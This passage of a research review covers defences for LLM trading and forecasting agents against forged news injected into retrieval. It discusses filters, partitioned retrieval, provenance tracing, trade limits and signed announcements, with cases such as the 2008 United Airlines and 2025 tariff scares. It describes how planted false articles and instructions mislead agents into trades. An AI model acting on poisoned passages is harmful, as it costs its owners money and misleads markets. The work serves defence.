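Combining the two defences changed 29% of decisions on days without an attack, and the share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. The filter discarded 39% of the genuine passages it processed. Each forecast also took 48 model calls instead of one, but the added expense is minor. A single forecast cost Zhang and Stadie about $0.003, so 48 calls at that price would cost about $0.14.

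The combination also requires control of the index, which a builder has over a private archive split into eight parts but not over the web. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the large forecasting systems, which search the open web and retrieve false articles most often, could use only the filter. But these systems may also be able to divide passages after the search, as Xiang and colleagues do with web search as their main example. A forecasting system could similarly give each web page to only one of its agents, even if several found it. Zhang and Stadie mention isolating sources in this way but did not test it, and a forger with several websites could still reach several agents.

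### How many honest sources each defence needs

Xiang and colleagues state that the main condition for their defence is that genuine passages bearing on the question outnumber the forged ones. Breaking news often fails this condition. A false report of a resignation at the pump maker may be the only passage in the archive on the subject, leaving no relevant genuine passages to outnumber it.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other. The model answers the question from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. If two sets tie for largest, the software prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.

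Whether this method would drop the false resignation report depends on the agent's question. Suppose the agent asks who the pump maker's finance chief is, and retrieves four older articles that name her, along with the false report that she has left. The older articles agree with each other and contradict the false report, so the software drops it. But the software would also drop a true report of her resignation, because most of the retrieved articles were written before the event.

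If the agent asks instead whether the finance chief has resigned, the older articles contain no answer. In experiments, Shen and colleagues had the model reply "I don't know" when a document lacked the answer, and removed those documents before checking for contradictions. Only the false report would remain, and the software would keep it because nothing contradicted it.

Their main guarantee covers attackers who control at most a fifth of the retrieved documents. If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, the limit would rise to just under half. The guarantee also requires the checker to find very few false contradictions between honest documents. With $m$ honest documents, its error rate on such pairs must satisfy

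$$\epsilon_1<\frac{\mu}{m},\qquad \mu<\frac{1}{2}.$$

With eight honest documents, the checker's error rate on honest pairs must be below 6.25%, and with forty it must be below 1.25%. The checker errs on about 9% of a standard test and 30% of a deliberately hard one. Those tests cover more than honest pairs, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give reason to doubt that the guarantee applies to the system as built.

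The defence still performed well in experiments. With GPT-4o-mini on RealtimeQA, placing one malicious document first among ten lowered an undefended system's accuracy from 77% to 49%, and the defended system's from 76% to 70%. The malicious documents contained planted instructions, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false facts.

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG differ on whether search rank is evidence that a passage is genuine. In RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues give rank no weight because they assume an attacker can manipulate it. In ReliabilityRAG, Shen and colleagues argue that search companies have spent over two decades fighting manipulation, so a forger will find it harder to reach the top of the results than the bottom. That is plausible for a large web search engine. In a fund's private archive, however, rank usually measures how closely a passage matches the question,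 so preferring high-ranked passages could favour a forgery about exactly the right company and event.

*TrustRAG* (2025) describes a system that filters the passages and then has the model combine what remains with its own knowledge. In one set of tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions on which the model gave the attacker's answer fell from 95% to 3%, and the share it answered correctly rose from 3% to 73%. The system may need fewer honest passages for old facts, because the model can also draw on answers from its training data, but that data doesn't cover recent news such as a resignation last night.

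The system in *TRIS* (2026) reorders passages and deletes none, so a person can still inspect a story that was wrongly demoted. In its tests on Natural Questions, a false passage ranked first for every question without the defence. With it, the false passages stayed among the fifty candidates but no longer reached the five that the model read. The defence can work only if the fifty candidates include honest passages to fill the top places. In a comparison on 30 questions, attacks designed to get around the defence succeeded 27% and 33% of the time against TRIS, and 20% and 30% against TrustRAG. The gaps are only one or two questions, too small to show which system is better.

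### What a detector can learn from text alone

Wang and Saxena pointed out that a filter that checks only a story's text can't distinguish a fabricated story from a true one with the same wording. Their argument also applies to stories that are merely similar, because to the extent that the filter can't distinguish them, it can block more fabricated stories only by blocking more genuine ones.

A standard result in probability puts a number on this. Let $o$ be the overlap between the two kinds of text, from 0 if they never look alike to 1 if they always do. For any filter,

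$$\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{fabricated})-\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{genuine})\le 1-o.$$

If the overlap is 90%, a filter that catches 95% of fabricated stories must block at least 85% of genuine ones.

Zhang and Stadie's results suggest that the overlap between forged and genuine passages depends heavily on how the forger writes. Their filter deleted 99.7% of invented articles and 34.2% of genuine passages, so the invented articles were fairly easy to tell apart. It deleted 34.8% of altered genuine articles, which is no better than deleting a third of all passages at random.

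Wang and Saxena limit their argument to detectors that assess each item separately, using only its text, before anyone has verified the story. The argument does not cover systems that compare the story with market data, look for independent reports or check who issued it. Nor does it cover partitioned retrieval and ReliabilityRAG, because they compare passages or the forecasts drawn from them. Wang and Saxena add that a defence must use information beyond the text, but that this is not enough, since a defence that stops the agent from acting on real breaking news is also useless.

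A filter that deletes everything would stop every attack, so a low attack success rate means little on its own. Two filters are comparable only if they block the same share of genuine news, so Wang and Saxena propose that researchers report attack success at a fixed false-positive rate. Because most filters have an adjustable threshold, Wang and Saxena want studies to report the whole curve of attack success against false positives instead of one convenient point.

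The researchers' reference points are their undefended agent, with 61.7% attack success and no false positives, and the star team, with 9.5% and about zero. They say a text-only filter would materially improve on the star team if it halved attack success while blocking at most 5% of real news. If they mean half the undefended rate, this is hard to follow, because 31% attack success with 5% false positives is worse than the star team on both measures.

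The star team's near-zero rate may overstate how well the defence works. Wang and Saxena test for false positives with the agent's normal news, and on such days the star team traded about as often as the single agent. But a team that is slow to believe dramatic stories could pass that test and still ignore a real resignation. A fairer test would include true reports of arrests, resignations and restatements, and count how often the defence kept the agent from acting on them.

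Wang and Saxena also outline a defence that limits the trade instead of deleting the story. It gives each item a trust score between 0 and 1, based on the agent's market data, the company named and agreement among sources, and limits how much the agent can change its position in proportion to the score. They have not reported results for it. An agent that sold a tenth of its pump-maker shares on an unconfirmed resignation would lose little if the story were false, and could sell the rest if the company later confirmed the resignation.

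## Tracking where each claim came from

A filter that checks only a story's text can't determine who published it first, when, or what its source was. This history is called the story's provenance, and two market scares show what can happen when readers don't know it. In September 2008 traders mistook a true story from 2002 for a new one, and shares of United Airlines' parent company lost three quarters of their value within minutes. In April 2025 several outlets repeated one unsourced claim about tariffs, which made it look confirmed.

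### United Airlines, 8 September 2008

In December 2002 the Chicago Tribune reported that United Airlines' parent company, UAL, had filed for bankruptcy. On the night of 6 September 2008, a link to that article appeared in a list of popular business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper with the same owner. *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives Google's account. The program that collects pages for Google News found the link at 10:36 p.m. Pacific time. The link had not been on the list when the program visited 19 minutes earlier. The article had no dateline, but the page around it showed a current date, 7 September 2008, and Google News indexed the story as new.

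On Monday morning a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a Florida investment newsletter, ran a routine web search for "bankruptcy 2008" and found the United Airlines story. The Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* reports that the reporter trusted the story because of the date and an item about Hurricane Ike on the same page. The newsletter posted a summary to Bloomberg's terminals at 10:53 New York time.

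Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstruct the next few hours. UAL's shares were trading at $11.85 when the summary went out, and at 11:00 they fell to $3. Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07, Bloomberg carried United's denial at 11:16, and trading resumed at 12:30 at about $11.25. The shares closed at $10.92, 11.2% below Friday's close, and took about a week to return to the price that the paper's model predicted from the wider market, airline shares and oil. Nasdaq let the trades stand, so investors who had sold at $3 could not reverse their sales.

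A fact-checker looking for invented events would have passed this article, because the bankruptcy had happened. But the text contained clues to its age, such as a UAL share price of 97 cents when the shares were trading around $12. In a statement carried by Out-Law News, the newspapers' owner complained that apparently nobody who passed the story on had read it, and pointed out that the readers' comments posted with it dated from 2002. It is unclear how the link got onto the list. The Sun-Sentinel said, in an account quoted by Talking Biz News, that nobody at the paper had opened the original file since 2003.

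The error came from mistaking the current date on the page for the article's publication date. Google News also indexed the article under the date it collected the page. A collection time shows that an article existed by then, which was enough to keep future articles out of Lu and Zhang's forecasting tests, but it doesn't show that the article is new.

### The tariff headline, 7 April 2025

At about 8:30 a.m. a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether President Trump would consider a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. Hassett replied that the president would decide. Less than two hours later, an X account with around a thousand followers turned this exchange into a headline that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) traces how the headline spread.

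| New York time | Outlet | Where it said the claim came from |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, on X | Hassett |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with over 800,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News | Hassett |
| 10:15 | CNBC, on air and then in a banner | Hassett, though an anchor added that they were still trying to source it |
| 10:19 | Reuters | CNBC |

Connecticut Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) reports that stock values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. At 10:33 CNBC reported that the White House had called the story fake news.

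Anyone who checked at 10:20 would have found the claim in four places, two of them professional newsrooms. All four reports apparently came from one misreported answer, and only Reuters named the outlet it had relied on. Both X accounts at first said they had seen the news on Reuters, which published it after they did.

Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied amid false*, found that the headline's origin is still unclear. The market had begun to rise at 10:09, before the first known post, and Hammer Capital later said that trading desks had been sending the headline since then. Czopek also cites a Wall Street Journal account that Walter Bloomberg's owner posted the headline after finding one other X post and taking the rising market as a sign that it was credible.

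But the rumour had probably moved the market, so the price was not independent evidence. An agent could make the same mistake. The trust score Wang and Saxena propose depends partly on market indicators, so a jump in the share price just after a false story could raise that story's score.

### A record for each passage

The software that collects the news has to record where a story came from when the story arrives, because the agents' later summaries often leave this out. The table shows an example record, with invented details, for the false story about a resignation at the pump maker.

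| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A small trade-news website | Helps decide how far to trust the story |
| Address | The full web address of the page | Lets the software check later for changes or a withdrawal |
| Publication time | Tuesday 21:40, as printed in the article | Shows how old the story claims to be |
| Collection time | Tuesday 21:52 | Gives the latest time at which someone could have written it |
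| Content hash | A short code computed from the exact text | Reveals changes and finds exact copies |
| Admitted by | An automatic feed that a named employee set up | Shows who answers for the source |
| Transformations | Split into three passages, the second used in Wednesday's summary | Connects the article to everything made from it |

A forger chooses the publication time printed on a page and can invent a publisher. The system observes the address, the collection time and the text directly, so a builder should store these separately from the publisher and publication time given on the page. A date at the top of a web page may be only the current date, so the publication time should stay "unknown" if the article itself has no date. Under that rule, Google News would have recorded no publication time for the United story, despite the date above it, and its builders could have held back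 any story without a publication time.

The hash changes completely if a single letter changes. In CNN's transcription, the CNBC banner repeated the first X post but with "expect" instead of "except", which is enough to change the hash. Finding copies therefore also requires a looser comparison of wording. Such a comparison could have caught the United story too, if the archive went back to 2002. A hash doesn't show who wrote a text, so checking authorship requires a digital signature.

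In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard vocabulary for these records. In PROV, an *entity* is a thing, such as an article, a passage or a report. An *activity*, such as splitting an article or writing a summary, is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is anyone or anything responsible for an activity, so the word covers people, organisations and ordinary software as well as AI agents. A *derivation* links an entity to the earlier ones it came from.

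### From the report back to the feed

Suppose the fund's system processes the resignation story as follows.

| Entity | Derived from | Activity | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | An unnamed source | Publishing | Trade-news website |
| Passage | Article | Collecting and splitting | Feed software |
| News summary | This passage and 29 others | Summarising | News analyst model |
| Risk review | News summary | Rating the company | Risk model |
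| Report sentence | News summary and risk review | Writing | Report model |
| Memory note | Report sentence | Saving | Memory software |

An editor who doubts the sentence in the report can follow the derivation links up the table, through the risk review and the news summary, to the one article from the trade-news website.

If the website withdraws the article on Wednesday afternoon, the software follows the same links downwards. Let $x\to y$ mean that the system made $y$ from $x$. The withdrawal then affects every entity that the links can reach from the article $x$, through any number of steps:

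$$\text{affected}(x)=\{\,y : x\to\cdots\to y\,\}$$

Here the set contains the passage, the summary, the review, the report sentence and the memory note. The software can stop the retriever from returning the passage, rebuild the summary from the other 29 passages, remove the note from the agent's active memory, and send a correction to everyone who received the report. If the fund also records which documents each order relied on, the same search finds the affected trades.

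The software first has to match the withdrawal to its own copy. Reuters's (2025) withdrawal notice for its tariff story includes the story's number, date and time, so a fund that had stored the number could find its copy at once. The notice also names CNBC as the source, so the fund could look for other stories based on CNBC's banner. Other withdrawals are harder to detect, such as Walter Bloomberg's, which simply deleted its post. Software would notice that only by visiting the address again.

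The fund should mark its copies as withdrawn instead of erasing them, since it may later have to explain a trade. It should mark only the reports, not the claim they made. On 9 April, two days after the false headline, Trump announced a 90-day pause for some tariffs on every country except China. A system that had labelled the claim false might have rejected the real announcement.

A harder problem is that a summary made from thirty passages has links to all thirty. Those links are reliable, because the software knows exactly what it put in the prompt, but they make too many documents look affected. Suppose a large forecasting system reads 300 different passages for each forecast, and publishers later correct one passage in a hundred, independently of one another. The share of forecasts with at least one corrected passage would be

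$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

Almost every forecast would need rechecking. The builder can shorten the list by having the model cite the passage behind each sentence, but the model may cite the wrong one. The safest course is to keep both kinds of link, start with the documents the model cited, and then search the rest for the withdrawn claim.

Retraction tracing also comes too late for most trades. Reuters issued its notice at 12:28, more than two hours after its first alert.

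### Counting origins instead of articles

The same links can tell an agent how many independent sources support a claim. For articles $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that make the same claim, let $o(a_i)$ be the earliest source to which the software can trace article $a_i$. Copies of one story have the same origin, so the number of independent sources is the number of different origins:

$$\text{independent sources}=\big|\{o(a_1),\dots,o(a_n)\}\big|$$

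In the tariff case, $n$ is 4 and the number of independent sources is 1. The thirteen articles about earthquake damage at the soda-ash factory also count as one source, because a single account posted them all.

The best evidence for grouping reports is a named source, as when Reuters cited CNBC. Shared ownership of accounts or websites also helps, as do matching sentences and unusual details that appear in every version. The software must also check whether an article supports the claim. At 10:14 ForexLive, a market news site, published an article warning that nobody knew where the tariff headline came from, and a simple search would have counted that article as another report of the claim.

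Two articles may not be independent even when the software finds no sign of copying. CNBC did not say on air where it had found the headline, and has declined to say since. In the Beijing case about false chip orders, a second person rewrote the first person's story, so neither the account nor the wording would have matched exactly. The attacker Wang and Saxena describe can post on several channels, and they want agreement between sources to count only if the sources are independent, however many there are. A cautious builder could therefore require positive evidence of independence, such as a known newspaper reporting that its own journalist had spoken to the company. An article with no traceable origin would then add nothing to the count of independent sources.

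Counting independent sources works least well for exclusives. If one newspaper learns of a real resignation from its own contacts, the count stays at one until the company or a rival newspaper confirms it. Early news has the same problem, because the first dozen articles often repeat a single report. Wang and Saxena note that checking across feeds takes time, during which the news loses value to a trader.

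Always requiring two origins would also block some of the best evidence. When the pump maker announces its finance chief's departure, forty outlets may copy the announcement, and they would all count as one source. But that source is reliable on this point, because the company knows whether the executive has left. The rule therefore needs an exception for announcements the system fetches from the company's own website, at an address the builder recorded in advance.

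### Rules that the model cannot override

The experiments give little reason to rely on the simplest way of using this information, which is to print it beside each passage and let the model weigh it. Three of the four models in Wang and Saxena's comparison still changed decisions because of false items with an adversarial label. The supervisor in the rebuilt AIA Forecaster often commented on weak sourcing, but Zhang and Stadie found that it had no rule for acting on those comments.

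Ordinary software can enforce such rules before and after the model runs. It can start with admission rights, which determine who may add evidence on which subjects. A fund might let any employee add meeting notes to its knowledge base, but accept a report of a new finance chief only from a company announcement or an approved news service.

Other stories can go into quarantine, where the system stores them but the retriever can't return them. Release should depend on confirmation or a person's decision, because a fixed delay may be too short. Half an hour would have been enough for the tariff claim, since CNBC reported the denial 22 minutes after the first known post. But Google News collected the United article about 33 hours before the newsletter summarized it, and the denial came 23 minutes after the summary. Nobody had corrected the article before then, probably because few people had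 read it, so a half-hour quarantine that began at collection would have released it long before anyone noticed the mistake.

Software can also control how a report describes a claim. If the resignation has only one origin, a program can block the report unless the sentence about the resignation names the website and includes the word "unconfirmed". This protects later readers better than leaving the wording to the model, though an agent that reads the report may still act on the claim. In Wang and Saxena's tests, describing a claim as unconfirmed reduced its effect but did not eliminate it.

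The last rule limits the size of the trade according to the grade of the source. The grades and amounts below are examples for an account with $20,000 of buying power.

| Evidence for the claim | Wording in a report | Largest trade based on it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own announcement, fetched from a known address | Stated as fact | The account's normal limit |
| Two independent origins | Attributed to both | $5,000 |
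| One identified publisher | "Unconfirmed" | $1,000 |
| Unknown origin | Left out | $0 |

### A $1,000 limit in practice

The agent in Wang and Saxena's replay also had $20,000 of buying power, and it bought about $16,000 of shares in response to each item of false good news. Suppose it reads one report of a takeover bid for the pump maker, whose shares were at $100 before the report. Wang and Saxena give 16% as the typical rise in a takeover target's shares, so a real bid would raise the price to $116. By the time the agent buys, the price has reached $112. If the report is false, the price returns to $100.

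| | Buys $16,000 without the limit | Buys $1,000 with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The report is true | Gains $571 | Gains $36 |
| The report is false | Loses $1,714 | Loses $107 |

The limit saves $1,607 if the report is false and gives up $535 if it is true. Whether it pays on average depends on how many such reports are true. Let $p$ be that share, and let $f$ be the part of the price rise that has already happened when the agent buys. For each share bought, the expected gain equals the expected loss when

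$$p\,(1-f)=(1-p)\,f,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=f.$$

Here $f$ is 12/16, or 75%. The limit saves money on average if fewer than 75% of these reports are true, and costs money if more are. It suits a slow agent better than a fast one, because a slow agent buys after more of the rise has happened. An owner might still accept some average cost to avoid a large loss on one false story. The same reasoning applies to selling after a report of a resignation.

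The limit must apply to the claim and all its copies together. If each one allowed its own $1,000 trade, a forger could get the full $16,000 by publishing sixteen articles.

No experiment has tested limits that vary with the source, but Wang and Saxena have simulated fixed ones. They first showed three newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fake headline and the text of the Emulex hoax. All three sold their whole position each time. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided in the same way, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs, but hard loss limits and automatic order freezes outside the model removed the effect.

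### Published designs and tests

Published designs largely lack these controls. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading agents and found that none of the 15 papers describes verifying a news item's source or checking the item against other outlets. They later summarised this finding more weakly, writing that none of the agents does both.

Wang and Saxena gave seven of the 15 designs no credit for protecting their news sources. Six earned partial credit for combining evidence through methods such as voting, ranking or debate, and the other two earned it for using curated or simulated inputs. The credit for combining evidence may be generous, since debate did not protect the team they tested. Seven of the 15 designs have released code, and none of those releases enforces a position limit or an automatic loss limit outside the model.

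There also seems to be no published test of provenance-aware retrieval on financial news. The nearest work is on tracing a false answer back to the texts responsible for it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) compares methods for doing this on collections that include Natural Questions, the general question set used to test PoisonedRAG. One method missed at least 90% of the poisoned texts in each of 27 tests, while wrongly flagging between 8% and 28% of the clean ones. A stored record of what went into the prompt would at least reduce the number of texts to check, but someone must first notice that the answer is wrong.

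A direct test in finance could reuse Zhang and Stadie's archives. Researchers would attach a publisher and an origin to every passage, apply the trading rules in ordinary software, and count how many false stories still led to a trade. They would also have to record how many genuine exclusives the rules held back, and for how long.

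## Signing corporate news

A fund's records can show which web page a story came from, but the company named on that page may have had nothing to do with it. The fund can check this if the company uses digital signatures, cryptographic marks that show which key signed a text and that the text has not changed since. If a pump maker signed its notices, for example, an agent could tell a real announcement of its finance chief's resignation from a forged one, however convincing the forgery.

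### Signing and checking a resignation notice

The company first creates two linked numbers. It keeps one secret, the private key, and publishes the other, the public key. Only someone with the private key can make a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. When the finance chief really resigns, the process has six steps:

1. Hash. The company's software computes a hash, a short code, from the exact text of the notice.
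2. Sign. The software combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature for this text.
3. Publish. The company releases the notice with the signature and a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches that the public key belongs to the company.
4. Verify. The agent's software computes the hash of the text it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.
5. Check the owner. The software looks at whom the certificate names and whether the fund trusts the authority that issued it.
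6. Check revocation. A company cancels a key if someone steals it, or if the employee who held it leaves. The software checks whether the key was still valid at the time of signing.

For a notice $m$ with hash $H(m)$, steps 2 and 4 are

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}\big(k_{\text{private}},H(m)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},H(m),\sigma\big)=\text{true}.$$

Forgers are most likely to exploit step 5, because a false notice signed with a forger's own key will pass step 4. The person who registered a web domain resembling Vinci's could probably have obtained a certificate for that domain too. The fund therefore has to record the pump maker's key or registered identity in advance and ignore any identity given in the notice.

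### One changed word

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows why an edit breaks the signature. For the hash, number the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26, add up the letters of the notice and take the remainder after dividing by 33. "Our finance chief resigned" adds up to 218, so its hash is 20. Let the private key be 7 and the public key 3. The company signs by raising the hash to the power of 7, and the agent checks by raising the signature to the power of 3, keeping only the remainder each time:

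$$20^{7}\bmod 33=26,\qquad 26^{3}\bmod 33=20.$$

The agent gets 20, which matches the hash. If a forger changes "resigned" to "retired", the letters add up to 216 and the hash becomes 18. The signature still gives 20, so the check fails. To pass the check, the forger would need a signature for 18, which requires the private key.

With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key, or rearrange the letters into another sentence with the same hash. Real RSA keys have hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a good modern hash function.

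A failed signature check does not show what changed or whether the change matters. A website that replaces curly quotation marks with straight ones breaks the signature, just as a forger's edit would. An agent should therefore treat a notice with a broken signature as unsigned and try to fetch the original.

### Passages and summaries

Retrieval systems split the texts they store into passages. A signature on a whole notice cannot verify any of these passages, because each has a different hash from the notice. A summary fails the same check, even if it is accurate.

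The simplest fix is to verify the notice when it arrives, keep an unaltered copy with its signature, and link each passage to that copy. Before a trade, the software can verify the copy again and confirm that the passage appears in it word for word. It can't check a summary this way, because a hash can't show that a paraphrase is faithful. A person or another program would have to follow the link and compare the two texts.

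A company could instead sign each paragraph separately, so that passages stay verifiable after the text is split. But suppose the pump maker writes in one paragraph that reports of a resignation are circulating, and in the next that they are false. The first paragraph would pass verification on its own and could mislead an agent that never saw the second. For short notices, it is safer to sign the whole text and give the model all of it.

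### Content Credentials for text

Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), is the most general of the available formats. Under its technical specification (C2PA, 2026), software gathers statements about a file, such as how someone made or edited it, adds a hash of the content, and signs the result. The statements, hash, and signature together form a manifest. A later editor can add a new manifest that lists the earlier file as an ingredient. A fund's summary could list the signed resignation notice as an ingredient, which would preserve the link to the original.

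Under C2PA's guiding principles, the standard covers only whether statements belong to the file they accompany, have the right form and remain unaltered, not whether they are good or bad. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* also stresses that the standard is not meant to determine directly whether content is trustworthy.

For corporate news, the signer's identity is a bigger problem. Trust rests on a chain of certificates leading back to a recognised authority (C2PA, 2025). But since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA's default list of authorities has been meant for certificates issued to hardware and software. A manifest that passes against this list may show which program signed a press release, but a forger can use the same program. To confirm that the pump maker issued the release, the agent needs a separate list of company certificates, which the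 specification allows its builder to supply.

C2PA did not support plain text until December 2025. Its method turns each byte of the manifest into one of 256 invisible characters, so that the manifest survives copying and pasting. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that this breaks Unicode's rules for those characters. They also suggest that the European Union's rules on labelling AI-generated text may have added urgency to the design.

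Many systems strip invisible characters from web text to guard against hidden instructions, and this would also delete a manifest encoded in those characters. If the system splits the notice into passages first, a manifest at the end stays only with the last passage.

The next version, 2.4, adds two methods, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the page for a free software library from Encypher, which also sells signing services. A publisher can put the manifest, or a link to it, in a comment or header block within the file, or in the head of a web page. The web-page method suits a company's news site best because it doesn't change the article's text. But collecting software that saves only the article text, and not the page's head, will lose the link.

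C2PA reported in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard. C2PA promotes the standard, and its figure doesn't separate text from photographs and video, so it can't be used to estimate how many listed companies sign their announcements. The programme that tests whether products create, sign and read manifests correctly began only in 2025. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to Wi-Fi certification. C2PA didn't release version 1.0 of its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* until July 2026.

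### Company credentials, news publishers and EDGAR

The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI) uses a cryptographic credential to connect a person to a role at a particular company. It builds on the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that many companies already have and that regulators and banks use to tell legal entities apart. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees these codes. XBRL International's *GLEIF makes the case for verifiable identity in digital documents* explains that the vLEI is needed because an ordinary signature on a PDF reveals little about which legal entity issued the document or whether the signer had the authority to issue it.

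GLEIF used the credential to sign its 2021 annual report (GLEIF, 2022). It later explained that the chief executive and the chair signed the whole report, while the finance chief and the auditors signed particular parts. A similar arrangement would suit the pump maker. Its company secretary could sign a resignation notice, and its auditors could sign a restatement.

A role's credential also has to end when the person leaves the role. Finextra's *How the vLEI enables digital verifiability in financial and ESG reporting*, a copy of a GLEIF article, describes a system that automatically notifies applications when a credential they rely on is revoked. An agent could therefore check whether the finance chief's credential is still valid. A valid credential would be weak evidence against a resignation story, because the company might take days to revoke it or the executive might still be working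 out a notice period. A revocation would be stronger evidence for the story, though it could also leak the news before the company announced it.

GLEIF's examples are its own reports, so they show how the method works more than they show demand for it. XBRL International's *GLEIF maps out the future of digital corporate identity* describes a planned standard that would let signers mark a whole company report, one section or a single fact as theirs. The standard would apply to reports in XBRL, the format many companies use to file accounts, so it would not cover most resignation notices, which are ordinary text.

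The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media, runs a list of verified news publishers. The IPTC confirms that a C2PA certificate belongs to the news organisation it names, and software can use the list to recognise that organisation's signature. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada were among the first members in 2024. A valid signature shows that a known newsroom published the item, but the IPTC does not check the story. The list probably covers only a small fraction of the outlets an agent reads, given that Lu and Zhang's archive alone had about 10,600 publishers.

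EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, is by far the most widely used of the four, because companies listed in the United States have to file through it. Until 2025 a company's staff and its outside filing agents could share one set of access codes. Since September 2025 each person who files has needed their own account with multifactor authentication, and the company's administrators decide who may file for it. The public copy of a filing usually has only a typed name as its signature, so a reader can't verify it the way an AI agent would verify a digitally signed notice. The reader has to rely on the SEC's website and its check of the filer at login.

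Wang and Saxena propose that agents act only on claims an issuer has signed, and give an EDGAR filing number as an example. They write that the necessary infrastructure does not exist yet, which is true of signed press releases. But for a resignation at a US-listed company, EDGAR already provides much of the benefit, as long as the agent fetches the filing directly from the SEC and checks that the company filed it.

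| System | What a successful check shows | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA Content Credentials | The file is unaltered since signing, and which certificate signed it | Over 6,000 organisations by C2PA's count, with plain text supported only since December 2025 |
| vLEI | A person with a stated role at a stated company signed | GLEIF's own annual reports are the main published example |
| IPTC publisher list | A known news organisation signed | Began with a few broadcasters in 2024 |
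| EDGAR login | The SEC accepted the filing from an authorised account | Required of US-listed companies |

### Six false announcements

None of these systems would help if the forger could get a valid signature. The six cases below show how much their protection depends on who holds the signing key.

On 14 May 2015 someone filed a false offer on EDGAR to buy the cosmetics company Avon, and Avon's shares rose 20%, as Zhang and Stadie note. The supposed bidder, PTG Capital Partners, had a name much like that of TPG, a real investment firm. EDGAR's login check did not stop the forger, who had working access. An agent that required Avon's signature would have rejected the false offer, but it would also reject genuine hostile bids, which are made without the target's consent.

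In September 2021, the press-release service GlobeNewswire distributed a false announcement that Walmart would accept payment in Litecoin, a cryptocurrency. Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story. Zhang and Stadie point out that a list of approved sources would not stop their attacker, because the attacker publishes through paid services that the list would include. GlobeNewswire is one such service. Checking for Walmart's signature would have caught the false release, but only if Walmart had kept the signing key to itself. If press-release services sign for their customers, anyone who opens a fraudulent account can get a genuine signature.

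Two of the remaining cases involved hijacked social-media accounts. The false post about explosions at the White House in April 2013 came from the Associated Press's real account. On 9 January 2024 someone gained control of the phone number attached to the SEC's X account, used it to take over the account, and falsely announced that the SEC had approved exchange-traded funds that hold Bitcoin. The SEC approved them the next day. An agent that waited for a signed order would have ignored the false post and traded on the real approval about a day later.

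| Case | Signature to require | Would have stopped it if | Would have failed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, 2000 | Emulex's | Emulex alone held the key | Internet Wire signed for its customers |
| Associated Press, 2013 | The agency's | Signing was separate from the social-media account | The posting software signed automatically |
| Avon, 2015 | The bidder's | The certificate authority had checked the bidder's identity | The forger had registered a real company with a similar name |
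| Vinci, 2016 | Vinci's | Newsrooms already had Vinci's public key | They accepted the certificate for the forged domain |
| Walmart, 2021 | Walmart's | Walmart alone held the key | GlobeNewswire signed for its customers |
| SEC, 2024 | The SEC's | The SEC kept the key away from its X account | Control of the account gave access to the key |

Company signatures suit the Emulex, Vinci and Walmart cases well. The same method works for the two hijacked accounts if the news agency or regulator signs with its own key. Avon is harder because the bidder was unknown. An agent should treat an unknown bidder's signature as proof of its registered name at most, and look for separate evidence that it has the money.

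All six verdicts also hold only if readers would have noticed a missing signature and acted on it. At the time, none of these organisations was known for signing its announcements this way, so a missing signature would not have made readers suspicious.

### Honest signatures on false statements

Wang and Saxena point out that a signature proves where a statement came from but not that it is true. Wirecard, a German payments company, repeatedly denied press reports of accounting fraud before it collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing. If Wirecard had signed those denials, the signatures would have passed verification. In the second forged Vinci email, by contrast, the forger correctly denied the dismissal but had no right to speak for the company.

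The objection is weaker for resignations. A company knows whether its finance chief has left, and has little reason to announce a false departure. Its denials deserve less trust, because it may want to hide a departure it is still negotiating. An agent can therefore treat a signed announcement as confirmation of a resignation, but if the company signs a denial, the agent should only mark the story as disputed.

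When a newspaper reports a resignation before the company announces it, the report has no company signature. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that genuine early rumours would fail their rule just as forged ones do. An agent that ignored everything without a company signature would let companies decide when bad news counted, and it would have trusted Wirecard over the newspapers. The IPTC list partly solves this problem, because a newspaper's signature shows that the report came from its newsroom. The fund can then give the report more weight than an anonymous post, while still recording that the company has not confirmed it.

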